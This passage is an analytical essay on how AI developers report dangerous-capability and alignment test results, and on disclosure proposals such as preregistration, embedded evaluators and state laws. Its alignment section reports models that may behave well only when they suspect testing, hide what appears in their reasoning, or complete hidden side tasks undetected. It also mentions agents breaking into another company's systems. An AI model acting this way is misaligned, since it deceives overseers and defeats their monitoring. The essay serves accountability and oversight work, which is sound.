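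Anthropic's case also depends on its safeguards. The company says that Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too many harmless requests, but still barred work that could also help an attacker in fields such as virology and toxicology. "The same safeguards" could therefore mean something different in September than in June.

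### Missing results and unsupported conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. He mainly objected that the companies published strong scores and then concluded that the models were safe without explaining how one led to the other.

| Model and risk | Company's conclusion | Published results |
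|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | On the cusp of helping novices, but not there yet | Close to the maximum on one test, as good as experts or better on three |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chemistry and biology | No dangerous capability | Six multiple-choice tests without human scores |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below the threshold | Many scores, with little explanation of which ones mattered |
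| OpenAI's deep research, hacking | No dangerous capability | 70% on professional-level challenges |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, hacking | No dangerous capability | Two of four network challenges solved |

Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might be dangerous. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

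A missing result is easy to confuse with an unsupported conclusion, because both leave the reader in doubt. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the developer published everything it has. If the claim would then follow, a result was missing. If it still wouldn't, the developer needs a better argument or a different test. More scores like those for o3 would not explain why a model that matches experts can't help a novice, but a good uplift trial of Mythos 5.1 could remove much of the doubt about that model.

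A reader should widen their range of estimates when a result is missing. If instead the report's conclusion doesn't follow from its published results, they can set the conclusion aside and judge the results directly, as Tom Reed and his colleagues did when they added human scores to Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some cases have both problems. For one set of three simulated hacking exercises, Anthropic didn't publish Opus 4's exact results. It reported only that the model had done "generally" better on all three than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. What readers could infer from this made the reassuring conclusion harder to understand.

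Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' elicitation was often poor. On part of a test of AI research ability, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same part, so the score depended far more on who ran the test than on which model they tested. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman said there might be a good reason for this, but wanted Anthropic to give it.

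Nobody openly spoke for the companies in the comments under the AI Lab Watch post. One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that real work requires long memory and continued learning that current tests don't, so good scores mean less than they seem to. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic now makes a related one, that its models have weaknesses its automated tests don't measure. But the commenter couldn't see why Anthropic had then thought that Opus 4 might be dangerous but not Sonnet 4. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did.

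### Have reports improved?

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, August 2025) describes a shift from arguing that models lack dangerous capabilities to arguing that safeguards contain them. Anthropic's handling of CB-1 fits this shift. Relying on safeguards makes weak evidence about capability less important, as long as the safeguards work.

The Mythos 5.1 card also meets some of his requests. Anthropic explains what each automated CB-2 test is for, sets a mark for it and names the weaknesses that decided the verdict, but doesn't say which results would put a model over CB-2. The top expert rating seems a natural candidate, but readers don't know whether one such rating would be enough.

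In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's July card, thezvi asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology filters than Opus 5 if the two are about equally capable, noting that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. The Mythos 5.1 card shows that such a comparison can reverse when the test changes. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Mythos 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.55 on an updated version. Anthropic published both sets of scores and considers the differences unimportant for CB-1.

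OpenAI's reports are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's April 2026 card "stingy" by comparison. A short report gives readers less material for checking its argument, though a longer one isn't necessarily sounder.

### A parallel case: alignment

The same distinction applies to claims about alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. In July 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low. It said it had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber tests. Anthropic had published a great deal of evidence, but that evidence did not justify its earlier confidence.

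More results of the same kind might not have helped. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic says that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would produce a long and complete record of good results.

The monitoring evidence has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports finding no long-term deception by Mythos 5.1 in internal use. It also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats these abilities as only weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but if it is, finding no deception is less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

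## What would developers have to disclose for the gaps to be estimated?

A reader of the Mythos 5.1 card has to guess whether Anthropic ran an uplift trial on that model, and Anthropic could remove the need to guess with one sentence. The sceptical reader's probability that the model crosses CB-2 would fall back from 26% to 20% if Anthropic stated that it had run no such trial, and would rise well above 26% if it stated that it had run one and was keeping the result private.

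Either statement would supply one fact that readers now have to assume, without revealing any biology. The main proposals for better reporting can also be judged by the missing fact each would supply.

| Disclosure | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all tests run, without scores | The denominator | The missing scores |
| The number of prompts and settings tried | How many results the developer could choose from | How good the attempts were |
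| A plan registered before testing | Which settings, scoring rule and threshold the developer chose in advance | Whether it also ran other tests |
| Every registered result | The missing scores for registered tests | What happened in unregistered tests |
| A confidential filing | That a regulator has some of the information | What the regulator saw |
| Reports by evaluators inside the company | Whether the developer's own account is complete | Anything the company may black out |

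### A list of every test

A list of every test, even without scores, would give readers the total number, which they need to calculate worst-case bounds. If the list named the tests, outsiders could run any unreported ones that are public benchmarks. If all the unreported tests concerned biology, readers would know to doubt the developer's claims about biology.

Developers don't provide such lists today. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) points out that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about whether the company tested the model on benchmarks it didn't report.

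Each entry in the list should also name the model snapshot and the setting, and give the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer could list ten tests and publish a score for every one, but have picked each score from 20 combinations of snapshot and setting.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends that researchers also disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tried, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the human pattern and presented them as proof that the finding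 was robust.

For a danger test, the number of attempts would tell readers how much to discount a reassuring result.

### Plans registered before testing

Preregistration means writing down a study's methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, and depositing the document somewhere that records the date. PREP-Eval adapts this to AI tests in six phases, which cover goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository, either publicly or privately. After the test, they publish or file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can still change their plans or explore unexpected results, but anyone who can read both documents will see that they did.

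A plan like this removes some of the choices described in earlier sections. For example, a registered rule for handling cheating would stop a developer from choosing afterwards among several time horizons like those METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol. A plan can also fix how results will be interpreted, for instance by stating whether a single top rating from an expert would put a model over CB-2.

Medical researchers use preregistration to stop people from adjusting a study until it shows an effect. In tests for dangerous capabilities, adjusting the prompts and tools until the model succeeds is good elicitation, so preregistration should instead prevent a developer from getting a low score with weak tools and looking no further. The plan should commit the developer to a minimum effort, such as the number of methods it will try, the computing budget and the point at which it may stop, while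 leaving it free to do more.

Carro and colleagues also consider evaluators who run a test first and then register it as if it were new. They argue that public registration discourages this because outsiders' comments may lead to changes in the plan, and the finished test would then no longer match it. The protocol doesn't stop a developer from registering ten tests and reporting three, or from running others without registering them.

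So far, hardly anyone registers AI tests in advance. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a plan registered before the test, including the decision criteria and the score the evaluators expect. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database, according to *PRML*, a Manifund project page whose author is developing a way to check such commitments.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

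A dated plan proves little if the researcher could have already run the test privately. This is always possible with a released language model, and each extra try takes seconds and costs pennies. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers register the whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the test on the first qualifying model released after that.

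To see whether manipulated findings would survive this, the researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged which of 100 peer reviews of scientific papers were written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share was presumably zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a finding as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

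They then tried the same configuration on the next model. Of the 23 manipulated findings about reviews, 17 (74%) did not carry over, and neither did 32 of the 44 (73%) about diaries. The researchers also followed their own advice and registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven findings they had manipulated on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Even when a simulated researcher registered the configuration that looked most likely to survive, at least 60% failed.

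Much of this is probably luck that disappears on a fresh test. When the true rate is 50%, a model that judges 100 pairs has a 31% chance of reaching 53% by luck alone. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable model-configuration combinations (24%) reached 53%. Configurations that reached it with one model reached it with the next 27% of the time, so the earlier success predicted almost nothing.

The method works much less well when a developer wants a low score on a danger test, because poor tools, or safeguards left on, will probably lower the next model's score as well as the current one's. The figure of 73% therefore doesn't mean that the method would stop 73% of misleading safety results. A developer also has its own next model long before the public does, so it could still run the test in private first. The method suits outside testers better. An institute could register a virology test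 now and run it on whichever advanced model came out next. In the period studied, the median wait would have been 10.3 days.

### Publishing every registered result

If a developer registers 200 tests and has to publish every result, it can't choose which of those 200 results to publish based on what they show. If publishing all of them is too much work, an auditor could draw 50 at random and have the developer publish only those. If 10 of the 50 were positive, readers could estimate that 20% of all 200 results were positive, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%.

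Both versions work only if the register is complete. Outsiders can't confirm that from published documents, so someone has to check the company's own records.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as the employees who assess risks, usually while working in the company's offices. Other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Evaluators could examine records such as test transcripts, elicitation logs and unredacted model reports, and compare the tests a developer ran with the results it published.

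The proposal's minimum scope covers only how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and alignment. A count of unpublished capability tests would have to be added to the agreement.

The value to the public depends on what evaluators may publish, and the paper distinguishes four levels:

- nothing at all
- a statement that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates
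- a summary of the findings
- a detailed report with the methods and evidence

It recommends a detailed report at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to others, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

The first two assessments fell short of this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. That summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had the right to black out any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which includes findings from the Anthropic visit, notes that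 some context was removed without every removal being marked.

Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the statement that an assessment took place. This would still help readers, because a developer with bad findings could not pretend that there had been no assessment. Withheld findings would then be worrying, unless developers often blocked reassuring ones too.

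A company that decides when to invite evaluators may choose a time when it expects a good report. Permanent access avoids this problem. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that access there will be ongoing.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report for each new model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The required items don't include the number of tests, so a developer could summarise 200 tests in one paragraph without giving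 the total.

The duty to report on models that a company uses only internally is weaker. Legislators removed assessments of these models from the public part of the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so only state officials see the summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it requires the same transparency report as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the regulator can add reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore require developers to provide a list of tests without passing another law.

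In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires them to run state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks and ensure that qualified independent evaluators also test their models. These requirements don't by themselves oblige a company to publish all the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators, whereas California's reports appear on the developer's website.

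Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements on these matters. Neither provision requires developers to disclose test results, but an auditor might discover that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, which would explain why the result was missing.

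| Law or code | What it requires about tests | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments and their results | The public |
| California, SB 53, internal use | A summary of risk assessments | State officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same public summary as in California | The public |
| EU code of practice | Evaluations, including by independent outsiders | Regulators |
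| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework on the use of third parties, and a yearly audit of compliance | The public for the framework, the auditor for the company's records |

When only a regulator sees the results, the public has to judge how well the regulator catches dangerous models. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the regulator publicly objects to 16 of them and to no safe ones. A model the regulator hasn't objected to then has about a 5% probability of being dangerous. If the regulator is short of staff and objects to only 4 of the 20, the probability is about 17%. A regulator that receives only summaries of the results will find it harder to identify the dangerous models.

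### Hazards, costs and padding

A public register of weapons tests could help attackers, since even the title of a test may reveal a promising idea. Readers could still count the tests if a developer registered each one under a label such as "biology test 7" and showed the details only to a government institute. The institute would then vouch for the details, as the STREAM standard allows.

A developer could also publish a hash of each test plan before running the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single letter in the file changes the string. The developer would later give the plan to the institute, which would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the plan. If a developer published 40 hashes and later accounted for only 30 of the plans, readers would know that ten were missing without learning what any of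 them tested.

Registration also takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could lengthen projects and add stress, though they recommended it overall. But Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its work. This is weak evidence because the institute is describing its own practice, but planning a test before running it may well save some repeated work. The list of completed tests should take little effort to produce, because software that runs automated tests can record each one.

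Some testing is hard to plan, because red teamers choose their attacks in response to what the model does. Vaccaro's template handles this by having researchers declare which analyses test a stated hypothesis and which are exploratory. For danger tests, the distinction matters mostly when a developer claims safety. If an expert gets a working weapon design out of a model during unplanned exploration, the danger is as real as if someone had predicted it. But if the experts find nothing, readers need to know how many there were, how long they worked and which version they attacked. A developer can register those details in advance without predicting what the experts will try.

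A developer could also pad the register with trivial tests. Suppose it runs ten serious tests, four of them with alarming results, and adds 90 that any model would pass. The share of alarming results falls from 40% to 4%. This would mislead people who read only a summary, and California and New York require only a summary. Readers who can see every entry can ignore the 90, particularly if each plan includes the result expected from a dangerous model.

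The hardest problem is getting developers to comply. US law requires the organisers of many medical trials to post their results on the register ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Voluntary enforcement by journals can work even less well. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an economics journal that required authors to deposit their data, where only 68 of 266 papers had the required entry.

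A register with such gaps is still much better than none, because everyone can see which results are missing and ask for them. If developers published 64% of their registered results, the worst-case range for the mean of all registered tests would be 36 percentage points wide. A regulator could narrow that range by fining companies for missing results, provided the fines were large enough to change their behavior. Before California passed SB 53, legislators cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.
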